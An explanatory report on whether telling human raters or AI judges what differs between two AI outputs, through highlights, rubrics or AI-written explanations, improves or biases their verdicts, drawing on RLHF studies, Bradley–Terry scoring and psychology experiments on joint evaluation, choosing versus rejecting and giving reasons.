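# Whether telling raters what differs between two outputs improves or biases their judgments

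## Comparison queries and what counts as a better judgment

A comparison query shows someone two outputs of an AI system, usually two answers to the same question, and asks which is better. The person answering is a rater; an AI that does the same job is an AI judge. Companies that build language models collect these choices in bulk and use them to train and rank the models. Choosing can be hard because the answers may be long, technical or nearly identical. Developers and researchers have tried to help by marking the passages where the two outputs differ, giving the rater a list of qualities to score, or attaching an AI-written argument for one side. Anything added to a query for this purpose is an aid. An aid can help a rater notice something that matters, but it can also push the rater toward whatever it points at, and a changed verdict alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

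Developers use comparisons mostly for tasks with no answer key that a program could check against, such as writing a poem. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert adds that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. Some comparison queries let the rater declare a tie, as on a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". For its early Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no middle, so raters had to favor one answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a typical recent case, 87 people used a five-point scale with a tie option to compare pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person.

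### From choices to scores

A pile of verdicts is no use for training until somebody turns it into numbers. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each output a score r. Then the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

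In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pair this formula with a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs r. They adjust the network until the formula gives the raters' actual choices as high a probability as possible. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The same formula can rank whole systems if each system gets a single score, fitted to its wins and losses. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, popularized this kind of leaderboard. Lambert puts the annualized revenue of Arena, the company behind the site, at about $100 million.

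The score r has to reflect everything that influenced the rater, including accuracy, tone, length, the rater's culture and, in Lambert's words, "whatever the framing of the comparison nudged them toward". An aid on the screen is part of that framing. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the theorem that justifies reducing preferences to one number, but it applies only to preferences that satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity. Lambert thinks that raters' preferences satisfy essentially none of them, but developers fit the number anyway because the training method requires one.

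### Three kinds of aid

To illustrate the aids, suppose someone asks an assistant what 180 °C is in Fahrenheit and whether a fan oven changes anything. Answer A reads: "About 350 °F. Set a fan oven about 25 °F lower." Answer B reads: "Great question! 180 °C is about 375 °F. Set a fan oven about 25 °F lower, and look at the cake a few minutes early." The exact conversion is 356 °F, so A gives the nearest mark on the dial, while B is 19 °F too high. However, B is friendlier, and its tip about checking the cake early is good.

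Difference highlighting marks or lists the places where the outputs differ, without indicating which output is better. Here it would colour the two temperatures, the greeting and the tip. A rater who had skimmed both answers would now see that the temperatures differ and may check them. But the greeting is coloured the same way as the temperatures, and a rater in a hurry could infer from this that they matter equally.

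A rubric is a fixed list of attributes, the single qualities on which a rater judges an output. Suppose the rubric covers accuracy, completeness and tone. It usefully makes the rater think about accuracy, but it also lets B win on the other two attributes.

An AI-written explanation gives a reason for a verdict. One explanation might be that A is better because 180 × 9/5 + 32 = 356. A rater can check that with a calculator in ten seconds, without needing other evidence. Another explanation might be that B is better because it is more thorough and anticipates a common problem. Both reasons are true, but they lead to the wrong choice.

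### Accuracy, agreement, speed and reflection

People who report that an aid worked may mean any of four things. The plainest is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match ground truth, a right answer that somebody has established independently of the raters. The oven conversion has one. Most professional writing does not, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, got around this by building the answer key in. They had a language model produce legal work at three intended levels of quality and asked practising attorneys to judge it. Direct choices between two documents matched the intended order 67% of the time; scores against a rubric matched it 54% of the time. Those figures measure accuracy only if the intended levels were real differences in quality. (An attorney with over thirty years' practice reviewed the method and found the differences realistic.)

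Speed is how long a verdict takes. In the same experiment, direct choices took less than half as long as rubric scores, so the faster method was also the more accurate one. A faster method isn't always more accurate, because an aid can also save time by leading people to stop reading.

Agreement, meaning how often raters give the same answer, is a popular measure because it needs no answer key, but it can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which tests a system for generating research ideas, two human annotators gave exactly the same verdict on 44% of pairs and two AI judges on 82%. When only opposite verdicts count as disagreement, the humans were compatible on 90% of pairs and the AI judges on 93%, so most of the gap between them came from ties. An aid could therefore raise exact agreement substantially just by making raters more or less willing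 to call a tie.

A more serious problem is that agreement may have nothing to do with quality. Raters can agree because they rely on the same surface cues, as Yang and colleagues point out, and an AI judge can repeat the same bias every time. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), an AI annotator was more consistent than people when judging the same research articles again, but the paper explicitly does not treat this as evidence that the AI was more accurate. The AI judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave the same verdict on repeated trials 86% of the time but agreed with one another only 76% of the time, so at least some of them were consistently wrong or biased.

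The remaining standard is fit with reflection, meaning whether the rater would stand by the verdict after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view. This may be the only standard available for questions of taste. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use stability as a stand-in. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

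Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two public datasets of human ratings and found that some people contradicted themselves sharply. One person scored the same exchange of hellos at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a rewording of it. They argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Less consistent raters also judged content about 13 points less harmful on average, and dropping them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. One would not expect this pattern if unstable answers were only noise around a true value.

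Stability alone doesn't show that a judgment is better. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent on every retest, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If raters see the same aid both times, their answers may also be more stable only because the aid hasn't changed. To learn what a rater thinks on reflection, an experimenter has to remove the aid at some point.

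### The accounting when there is a right answer

Suppose that one output is correct and that the aid points at one of the two. Let q be the share of queries on which it points at the correct one. Write a_R for the raters' accuracy on those queries and a_W for their accuracy on the queries where the aid is wrong. Then

assisted accuracy = q·a_R + (1 − q)·a_W.

Take raters who are right 70% of the time without help. With the aid they reach 85% when it is right and fall to 45% when it is wrong. If the aid is right on 80% of queries, assisted accuracy is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 45 = 77%, a gain of seven points. If it is right on 60%, the sum comes to 69%, a loss of one point. The break-even is where fifteen points gained on the good queries cancel twenty-five lost on the bad ones: 15q = 25(1 − q), so q = 0.625. (An aid that is right 65% of the time is a worse judge than these raters are, and it still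 helps them slightly, because they resist some of its mistakes.)

The two accuracies correspond to two ways of misusing advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the example, over-reliance appears as the fall from 70% to 45%. Fact-checking experiments have measured this kind of drop directly. Under-reliance partly explains why a_R is no higher than 85%.

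Real effects can be smaller, whether the advice is right or wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) assembled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks ranging from assessing skin lesions to detecting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. The reported differences imply that its advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong, for a net gain of roughly three. People were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80%.

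Berger and colleagues got better decisions with the same AI when people didn't see its verdict. They recombined the recorded judgments so that one unaided person and the AI decided separately, and a second unaided person broke any tie. This beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In the worked example, raters are equally good on queries where the aid is right and queries where it is wrong, but this is a simplification. Tie-breakers chose correctly 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the reverse was true. People and AI tend to get the same cases wrong, so low accuracy where the aid is wrong may partly reflect hard questions. A fair estimate of over-reliance therefore compares raters with and without the aid on the same queries.

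a_R and a_W also change when the aid improves. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who adds the AI's evidence to her own. She gains from evidence that is new to her, but if the AI repeats something she already knew and she doesn't notice, she counts it twice. For example, if four equally good clues make her right 76% of the time and the AI repeats one of them, her accuracy falls to about 75% under the model's assumptions, even though the AI told her nothing false. If she trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap, a more capable AI can make her less accurate once she already has more than half of its evidence, and some distrust then protects her.

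People can also distrust an AI too much. Kong and colleagues fitted the model to an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. Accuracy rose by 21 points, yet people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap result implies that highlighting a difference the rater has already seen and weighed adds no information, though it may well lead the rater to give that difference more weight.

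### A push that every rater shares

Where there is no right answer there is no q to estimate. The Bradley–Terry formula still allows a simple picture of what an aid can do. Add a term s for the push toward A:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + s).

Suppose the two outputs are equally good, so that r_A = r_B, and let the push s be 0.5. Each rater then picks A with probability σ(0.5), about 62%. Adding raters makes the estimate of that share more precise but doesn't change its expected value. Without the push, two raters would agree half the time by chance. With it, they agree with probability 0.62² + 0.38², about 53%. A team that tracked agreement would record this as a small improvement, even though neither output is better. The reward model has no term for s, so fitting it attributes the whole 0.5 to a difference in quality.

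Biases that differ from rater to rater, with no overall tendency, largely cancel out as judgments accumulate, but a bias that raters share does not. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, for example, AI judges' preference for whichever output came first skewed majority verdicts even over repeated trials.

Working conditions could produce such a shift in people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit to check whether raters under sustained strain, for instance from hours of distressing material, begin to reward different things, such as immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of the verdicts comes from raters in that state, and the state shifts their choices by δ, the pooled preference shifts by f·δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The fitted score gap is then only about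 0.12, but training can amplify its effect. In the idealized case, the odds of producing the favoured answer over its rival grow by a factor of exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. At λ = 0.1, that factor is about 3.3.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting content are also likely to make similar errors, so each extra verdict adds less new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the headcount by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the pooled estimate less certain than one from the same number of independent raters. It does not cause the bias in their model, where the shift f·δ would be just as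 large if every rater erred independently.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the effect in RLHF data. The same reasoning still applies to aids, which are easier to study than strain. When every rater sees the aid, f is 1. An experimenter can remove the aid from a random half of the queries and estimate the push by comparing the two halves. Testing a reward model against new verdicts from raters with the same aid would not reveal the push, because those verdicts contain it too.

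Giving every rater the same aid can make a panel's majority less accurate even when it makes each rater more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if each voter does better than a coin flip and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added. Evidence that all the voters see breaks that independence. The raters described earlier are right 70% of the time alone and 77% with an aid that is right on 80% of queries. If unaided raters err independently, and aided raters err independently once the aid's verdict is fixed, a majority of eleven is right about 92% of the time without the aid and about 87% with it. The aided majority does worse because the aid, when wrong, misleads most of the raters at once.

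The difference grows as raters are added. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that such a majority's accuracy converges to the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading, which here is 80%. The unaided majority would approach 100%. This overstates the unaided raters' advantage, because in reality they share a language, instructions and many misconceptions. Still, an experiment that reports only individual accuracy can miss this kind of loss, which matters for RLHF because it pools raters' judgments by design.

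### What the raters are there for

So far, "bias" has meant pushing raters away from the better output, or toward one output when neither is better. For much of what raters judge, people must decide whose standard to use before they can say which output is better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

In the role of extension, raters apply the judgment of the system's designers to cases the designers have no time for. If a rater departs from what the designers wanted, the designers can overrule the rater. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and when hiring raters they used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own labels.

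As evidence, raters inform the designers about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. As an authority, a representative group of raters has the standing to decide, somewhat as a small legislature would, and its decision is binding because of who its members are. Coyne would use raters as an authority on political controversies and leave matters of style mostly to the designers.

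The raters' roles call for different checks. Comparing raters with the designers' own labels makes sense for extension. High agreement among raters is a reasonable sign for extension and for evidence about facts. Neither check fits evidence about a community's attitudes, or authority, because the designers may need to record disagreement.

Suppose that highlighting "Great question!" in the oven example leads more raters to choose the plainer answer A. If the designers want a plain house style and the raters' job is to extend it, the highlighting has corrected them. If the raters are there as evidence of what ordinary users like, the same push is a bias, because ordinary users read the answer without highlighting. If the raters hold authority over tone, the highlighting improperly influences a decision that is theirs to make, unless it shows them something they would want to weigh. Which of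 the two temperatures is right is a question of fact, so a push toward 350 °F is a correction even if the raters liked the other answer's tone better.

A single verdict on that pair covers both the number and the greeting, so one aid can both correct and bias the rater's judgment. Coyne proposes splitting the judgment into separate dimensions and collecting each under the role that suits it. Few instructions do this. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but were not told whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Raters who do not know whose standard to apply may look to the aid for guidance, and can easily take a coloured greeting as a hint that greetings count.

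## What psychologists found about comparing and giving reasons

Psychologists were studying how people compare options, and what happens when they explain their choices, decades before language models were trained on ratings. Participants priced second-hand dictionaries, decided imaginary custody cases and tasted jam. None of them judged AI outputs with an aid, so any prediction from these experiments about highlights, rubrics or explanations is an extrapolation. But the experiments show several ways that drawing attention to a difference can change a judgment, and some also show whether the change was an improvement.

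### Numbers that mean little alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted a used music dictionary for between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. A gap that size would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Students who saw both offered clearly more for the torn one, and this reversal was much too large to be chance.

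Hsee calls seeing both options "joint evaluation" and seeing only one "separate evaluation". He explains the reversal by how easy each attribute is to evaluate. A student looking at a single dictionary can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot but knows that a torn cover is bad, so the cover largely determines how much the student would pay. A student who sees both dictionaries can judge the number of entries by comparing them.

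To test this, Hsee had 112 students set salaries for one or both of two candidates for a programming job. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a language called KY, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate also rated how clear an idea they had of what the figures meant, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for the number of programs. As the explanation predicts, students who saw only the candidate with better grades offered more than those who saw only the experienced one, while students who saw both tended to offer the experienced one more.

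Knowing the range of a number can make it meaningful even without a second option to compare. Hsee showed 202 students one or both of two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of .003%; the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of .01%. Students who saw one machine paid more for the player with the larger capacity, while those who saw both showed the usual reversal and paid more for the one with better sound. Hsee told other students that distortion in most such machines runs from .002% (best) to .012% (worst). The reversal disappeared, and these students paid more for the better sound whether they saw one machine or two. The range let them judge how large the difference was by the standards of the market, whereas highlighting the two percentages would have shown only that they differed.

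Whether the joint verdict is better depends on the case. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who each saw one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. They were right, because the owner can throw the broken pieces away. The answer is less clear in an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), which Hsee also describes. People judged ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. Most who judged the settlements one at a time rated $500 for each side above $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour. When they saw the two side by side, most preferred the $600. Comparing the settlements makes the extra $100 easy to see, but doesn't establish how much fairness is worth.

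The oven example from earlier resembles the dinnerware example. A cook who sees only Answer B has little reason to doubt that 180 °C is 375 °F, but one who also sees Answer A's 350 °F has a reason to check. A comparison query already shows both answers, so highlighting helps only if the rater would have missed the difference, which is more likely in two pages of text than in two lines. An explanation that gives the exact conversion makes the temperature easier to judge, much as the distortion range did for Hsee's students, whereas a rubric with a row for accuracy only gets the rater to think about it.

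### Differences that fade once the comparison is over

Seeing options side by side can also make a difference look more important than it will turn out to be. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some students compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, while others saw only one figure. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 9.

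| Copies sold | Happiness, comparing all four figures | Happiness, seeing only this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

The difference between 80 copies and 240 was more than five points for the students who compared, and less than one point for the students who saw a single figure. Hsee and Zhang argue that someone who sees one value mostly notices whether it is good or bad relative to zero or some other reference point, and hardly notices differences between two good values that are obvious in a comparison. The students who compared did not exaggerate the difference between no sales and 80, where the result changes from bad to good. The bias also did not appear when Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade from A to D, presumably because students know exactly what each grade means.

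The bias can lead to bad choices. In another of their experiments, students in China could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of those choosing for themselves, 65% took the failure and the larger chocolate, as did 65% of those choosing for someone else. Other students got one combination without knowing about the other. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41 and those who wrote about a failure −0.71. The size of the chocolate made no reliable difference to how much they enjoyed it.

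In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated the first two experiments of the 2004 paper with 824 people online. They reproduced the poem-book result, but the other experiment, in which people worked with lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words, did not consistently show the bias. This weakens the case somewhat, because the poem-book experiment measured only imagined happiness, while the word lists gave people something to experience. They did not repeat the chocolate experiment.

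Most people who use an AI system read one answer and never see the alternative. A rater who compares an answer with nine examples to one with twelve may therefore reward a difference that no user would notice. This problem should get worse if the rater also sees the three extra examples highlighted, a rubric row that scores thoroughness separately, or an explanation that presents the difference as a reason to prefer one answer ("B is more thorough").

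The argument applies much more to what users enjoy than to what is true. Someone who reads only Answer B may be happy with 375 °F and discover the error only after baking the cake. Comparing answers helps raters judge accuracy because it exposes what a reader of one answer would miss. For length, tone and thoroughness, Hsee and Zhang advise making predictions under conditions as close as possible to separate evaluation. A developer could do this by showing some raters only one output each and checking whether the highlighted difference still affects their scores.

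### Features that only one option has

In a 1989 study, the psychologists Houston, Sherman and Baker gave people pairs of options that shared their good features but had different bad ones, or shared their bad features but had different good ones. The shared features tended to cancel out, so people chose based on the unique ones. They gave more weight to the unique features of whichever option came second, so they leaned toward that option when its unique features were good and away from it when they were bad.

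The usual explanation is that people focus on the second option and check its features against what they remember of the first. They notice features that only the second option has, but may never consider those unique to the first. Hodges and Hollenstein, in *Direction of Comparison in Typicality Judgments*, found that the effect extends beyond preferences to students' judgments of how typical film stars or fraternity members were of their group. When the unique features of the two people being compared were unusual, the second person seemed more unusual than the first, even though others had rated them equally typical.

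When raters compare two outputs, it mostly makes sense for them to ignore what the outputs share, since a mistake in both gives no reason to prefer either. Highlighting only the differences encourages them to do this. But if raters can also answer that neither output is acceptable, they may miss a serious error that both contain, because it isn't highlighted.

Giving extra weight to the second output is harder to defend, but developers can randomize the order so that the effect adds disagreement without favouring either output overall. A written list of differences could bring back an overall bias. If the list always describes Answer B ("B adds a tip", "B greets the user"), it may lead every rater to judge B against A, whichever answer they read first. Nobody tested such a list in these experiments, but if the explanation is right, it would help B when the additions are good and hurt B when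 they are bad.

A rubric might reduce the imbalance, because the rater has to check both outputs for every attribute. Similarly, Hodges found in *Reasons for the Referent* that the order of the options mattered less when students listed reasons before rating two candidates for student government or two college courses. Their reasons suggest that they had considered the unique features of both options and formed a more general opinion of each.

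### Choosing and rejecting

In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that people often judge two options differently when asked to reject one than when asked to choose one, although rejecting the worse option should be equivalent to choosing the better one. In his best-known problem, people acted as jurors in a custody case. Parent A was average in most respects. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also minor health problems and a lot of work-related travel. Asked who should get custody, 64% named Parent B. Asked who should be denied it, 55% also named Parent B. If the questions were equivalent, those shares would add up to 100%, but they came to 119%.

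Shafir's explanation, which he calls compatibility, is that people look for merits when they choose and for flaws when they reject, so an option with many of both is chosen more often and also rejected more often than an option with few of either. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight of Shafir's original problems to 1,026 people online. Two problems showed an effect similar to Shafir's, two showed the opposite and four showed none. The average effect was about zero.

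Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the meaning of the descriptions had changed. In a new survey, "relatively stable social life", which had once seemed neutral, scored 2.6 on a scale from −5 to 5, so Parent A no longer looked average. The original ratings are lost, so nobody can measure how much opinion had changed. Shafir and Cheek wrote two updated versions of the custody problem and reproduced the original result with both.

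| Custody problem | Award to Parent B | Deny to Parent B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir's original, 1993 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, original wording | 54% | 48% | 102% |
| Shafir and Cheek, new attributes for both parents | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Shafir and Cheek, original Parent B, revised Parent A | 67% | 52% | 119% |

In 1997, the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed a rival explanation called accentuation. He argued that people feel a stronger need to justify a choice than a rejection, and that looking for a justification strengthens their preference for the option they already find more attractive. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that their results fitted this pattern. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, adds that the pattern could arise simply because rejecting is harder and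 people do it more carelessly. Suppose that 70% of people prefer Parent B and award B custody when asked to choose. If carelessness shifts the split to 60–40 when they are asked to reject, 40% will deny Parent B custody. The two shares add up to 110%, although nobody has weighed merits or flaws any differently.

Ganzach concludes that no study of this design supports compatibility over accentuation. However, carelessness and a weaker need to justify can each pull a majority toward 50% but not past it, so neither should make most people reject the more popular parent. In the first of Shafir and Cheek's new versions, 57% of 280 people rejected the parent whom 71% of the other group had chosen. If people were equally likely to reject either parent, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. So compatibility may well be real in this case, but the failures on most of the original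 problems make it a poor basis for predicting what raters will do.

Answer B in the oven example has a bad error, a friendly tone and a useful tip. If the compatibility explanation is right, an aid that lists only flaws should hurt B more than it would hurt a bland answer, and an aid that lists only merits should help B more. If the accentuation explanation is right, there is reason to be careful about requiring written justifications. Raters who must defend their verdicts may be more likely to side with the output that most already preferred, which would raise agreement even though they had learned nothing new about either output.

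### Putting reasons into words

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that spelling out reasons can move people away from expert opinion. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* quotes Benjamin Franklin recommending this kind of analysis to the scientist Joseph Priestley, whom he advised to list the pros and cons in two columns over three or four days and then see where the balance lay.

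In their first experiment, 49 students tasted strawberry jams. According to a teaching guide from JoVE, a publisher of science videos, the five jams ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th among 45 brands that trained tasters had rated for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Students who analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams agreed less with the trained tasters than students who only rated the jams. Wilson and Schooler argue that people focus on the reasons that come to mind, which may not be the ones that matter. For example, a student may find it easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to say what makes it taste good, and is then likely to mark the jam down for being lumpy.

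Their second experiment, in which 243 students chose college courses, comes closer to a rubric. One group analysed their reasons, another evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of analysis led to choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest a different cause for the group that evaluated every attribute, which is that nearly every course has good and bad points, so rating them all pulls overall judgments toward the middle and makes the courses harder to tell apart.

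A rubric with this effect would shrink the gap between the outputs' Bradley–Terry scores without pushing raters toward A or B. If a two-point lead shrinks to one point, the share of raters who pick the better output falls from 88% to 73%. This could partly explain why the attorneys in Yang and colleagues' experiment did worse with rubric scores than with direct choices, although other causes are possible.

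Expert rankings may be the wrong standard for jam. A student who likes a jam that the experts ranked 44th has not made a mistake, and if raters are there to show what ordinary people enjoy, moving away from the experts is not necessarily a loss. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude is not harmful in itself and might even make the attitude better informed. They still expect harm in many cases, because they assume that people left alone often form satisfactory preferences. They also found that people who had analysed their reasons were later less satisfied with what they had chosen, which is evidence of harm that doesn't depend on expert rankings.

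Hodges's students, on the other hand, seem to have judged better after listing reasons. A plausible explanation is that listing reasons helps when it corrects a fault in the unaided judgment. Hodges's students were neglecting the first option in their comparisons, and listing reasons drew their attention back to it. The jam tasters already agreed fairly well with the experts, and analysis replaced impressions that were hard to put into words with reasons that were easy to state. If so, written reasons would be more useful for checking a calculation than for judging whether a joke is funny.

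The people in all of these experiments came up with their own reasons, whereas an AI-written explanation gives every rater the same ones. If one student fixes on lumps and another on colour, averaging their ratings partly cancels their mistakes. Averaging doesn't remove the error when they all read the same explanation about lumps, because their ratings shift in the same direction. But an explanation can also contain a fact that none of the raters would have thought of, and the jam experiment didn't test that case.

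### Preferences that form during the question

This research suggests that people often form a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already had. Ghafouri and colleagues apply the idea to RLHF by asking how much a rating reveals about what the rater values. It reveals nothing if it is a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no opinion but answers because the task requires it. It reveals something if it is a constructed preference, because the person formed it from considerations that matter to them, though different considerations might have come to mind on another day. When one rater twice scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, the scores were 87 and 54. The rater may have seen the reply as balanced one time and evasive the other.

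A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what they do. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the three categories as regions on a scale of how much signal a rating carries. They put measurement artifacts, such as ratings from someone who misread the task, in a separate category.

Telling raters what differs between two outputs should have the least influence on genuine preferences. It can easily sway preferences that raters construct while judging, by making one consideration more prominent than the rest. If raters have no attitude at all, highlighting a difference could produce a consistent majority that reflects only the highlighting.

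Ghafouri and colleagues studied how stable real ratings are by searching two public datasets for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. People rated chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both on 100-point scales. The researchers counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found one in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. People who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

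They then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the question and answer were identical but the scores were at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They picked these cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends partly on judging the content. For example, an erratic score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because there is little in a greeting to have an opinion about.

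The finding that dropping inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts comes from one study, PluriHarms. In the paper's introduction, Ghafouri and colleagues write that the same filtering moved mean ratings by 13.2 points, but in their analysis this figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. Some of the gap may also come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The reversed labels may not be more accurate than the originals. Ghafouri and colleagues had no independent measure of harm to check them against, and they leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

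Neither dataset compared ratings with and without an aid, so the analysis can't show whether highlights or explanations make judgments better, worse or different. It does show that a small change can move a score. When the same person rated two PluriHarms requests that had the same meaning but different wording, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. An aid changes what the rater sees at least as much as rewording does.

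A similar repeat test could measure the effect of an aid. Each rater would judge some pairs twice without the aid, to show how much verdicts change anyway, and other pairs once with it and once without, in random order. Any additional changes in the second set would be due to the aid.

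## A table of differences shown after a first choice

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran something close to a repeat test of this kind in *Predicting Text Preference Via Structured Comparative Reasoning*. People judged a pair of texts, then saw an AI-written table of the differences and were asked whether they wanted to change their judgment. Tables that had passed a consistency check moved raters toward the right answer, while unchecked tables misled some of them.

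### Building the table

The tables were originally meant for an AI judge. A language model, Google's PaLM 2, first names a few aspects on which to compare the texts. It either proposes new ones for each pair or uses five fixed aspects that it drew earlier from 50 sample pairs. For each aspect it then writes what is true only of the first text, what is true only of the second, and what the two share. The table doesn't name a winner. For the oven answers from earlier, it might look like this:

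| Aspect | Only in A | Only in B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | About 350 °F | About 375 °F | |
| Baking advice | | Look at the cake early | Set a fan oven 25 °F lower |
| Tone | Plain | Greets the user | |

Language models of that period often contradicted themselves in such comparisons. A draft might list the fan-oven advice as common to both answers and then again as a strength of B. The system therefore writes eight drafts and runs a knockout tournament. In each round, a model compares drafts in pairs and keeps the one whose "both" column overlaps less with the other columns. This takes seven comparisons, while an exhaustive search takes 56. In a test on pairs of summaries, an AI judge matched the human labels 63% of the time with a randomly chosen draft, 71% with the tournament winner and 73% with the draft from the exhaustive search.

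The tournament checks only whether a table is internally consistent. A draft with the false claim that only B mentions fan ovens will pass as long as the advice doesn't appear in another column. Yan and colleagues also used automatic measures to score how well tables covered the texts and followed from them. The scores hardly differed between versions of the system, and Yan and colleagues suspect that the models were inventing names and places that such measures miss.

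### Raters before and after

For the human study, Yan and colleagues used 100 pairs of chatbot answers and 100 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Three annotators from an internal pool judged each pair. They first chose one text or called a tie. Then they saw a table of differences, said whether it made them reconsider, and gave reasons if they changed their verdict. All three annotators gave usable responses on 96 of the chatbot pairs and 98 of the Reddit pairs. A verdict scored +1 if it matched the dataset's label, 0 if it was a tie and −1 if it was wrong.

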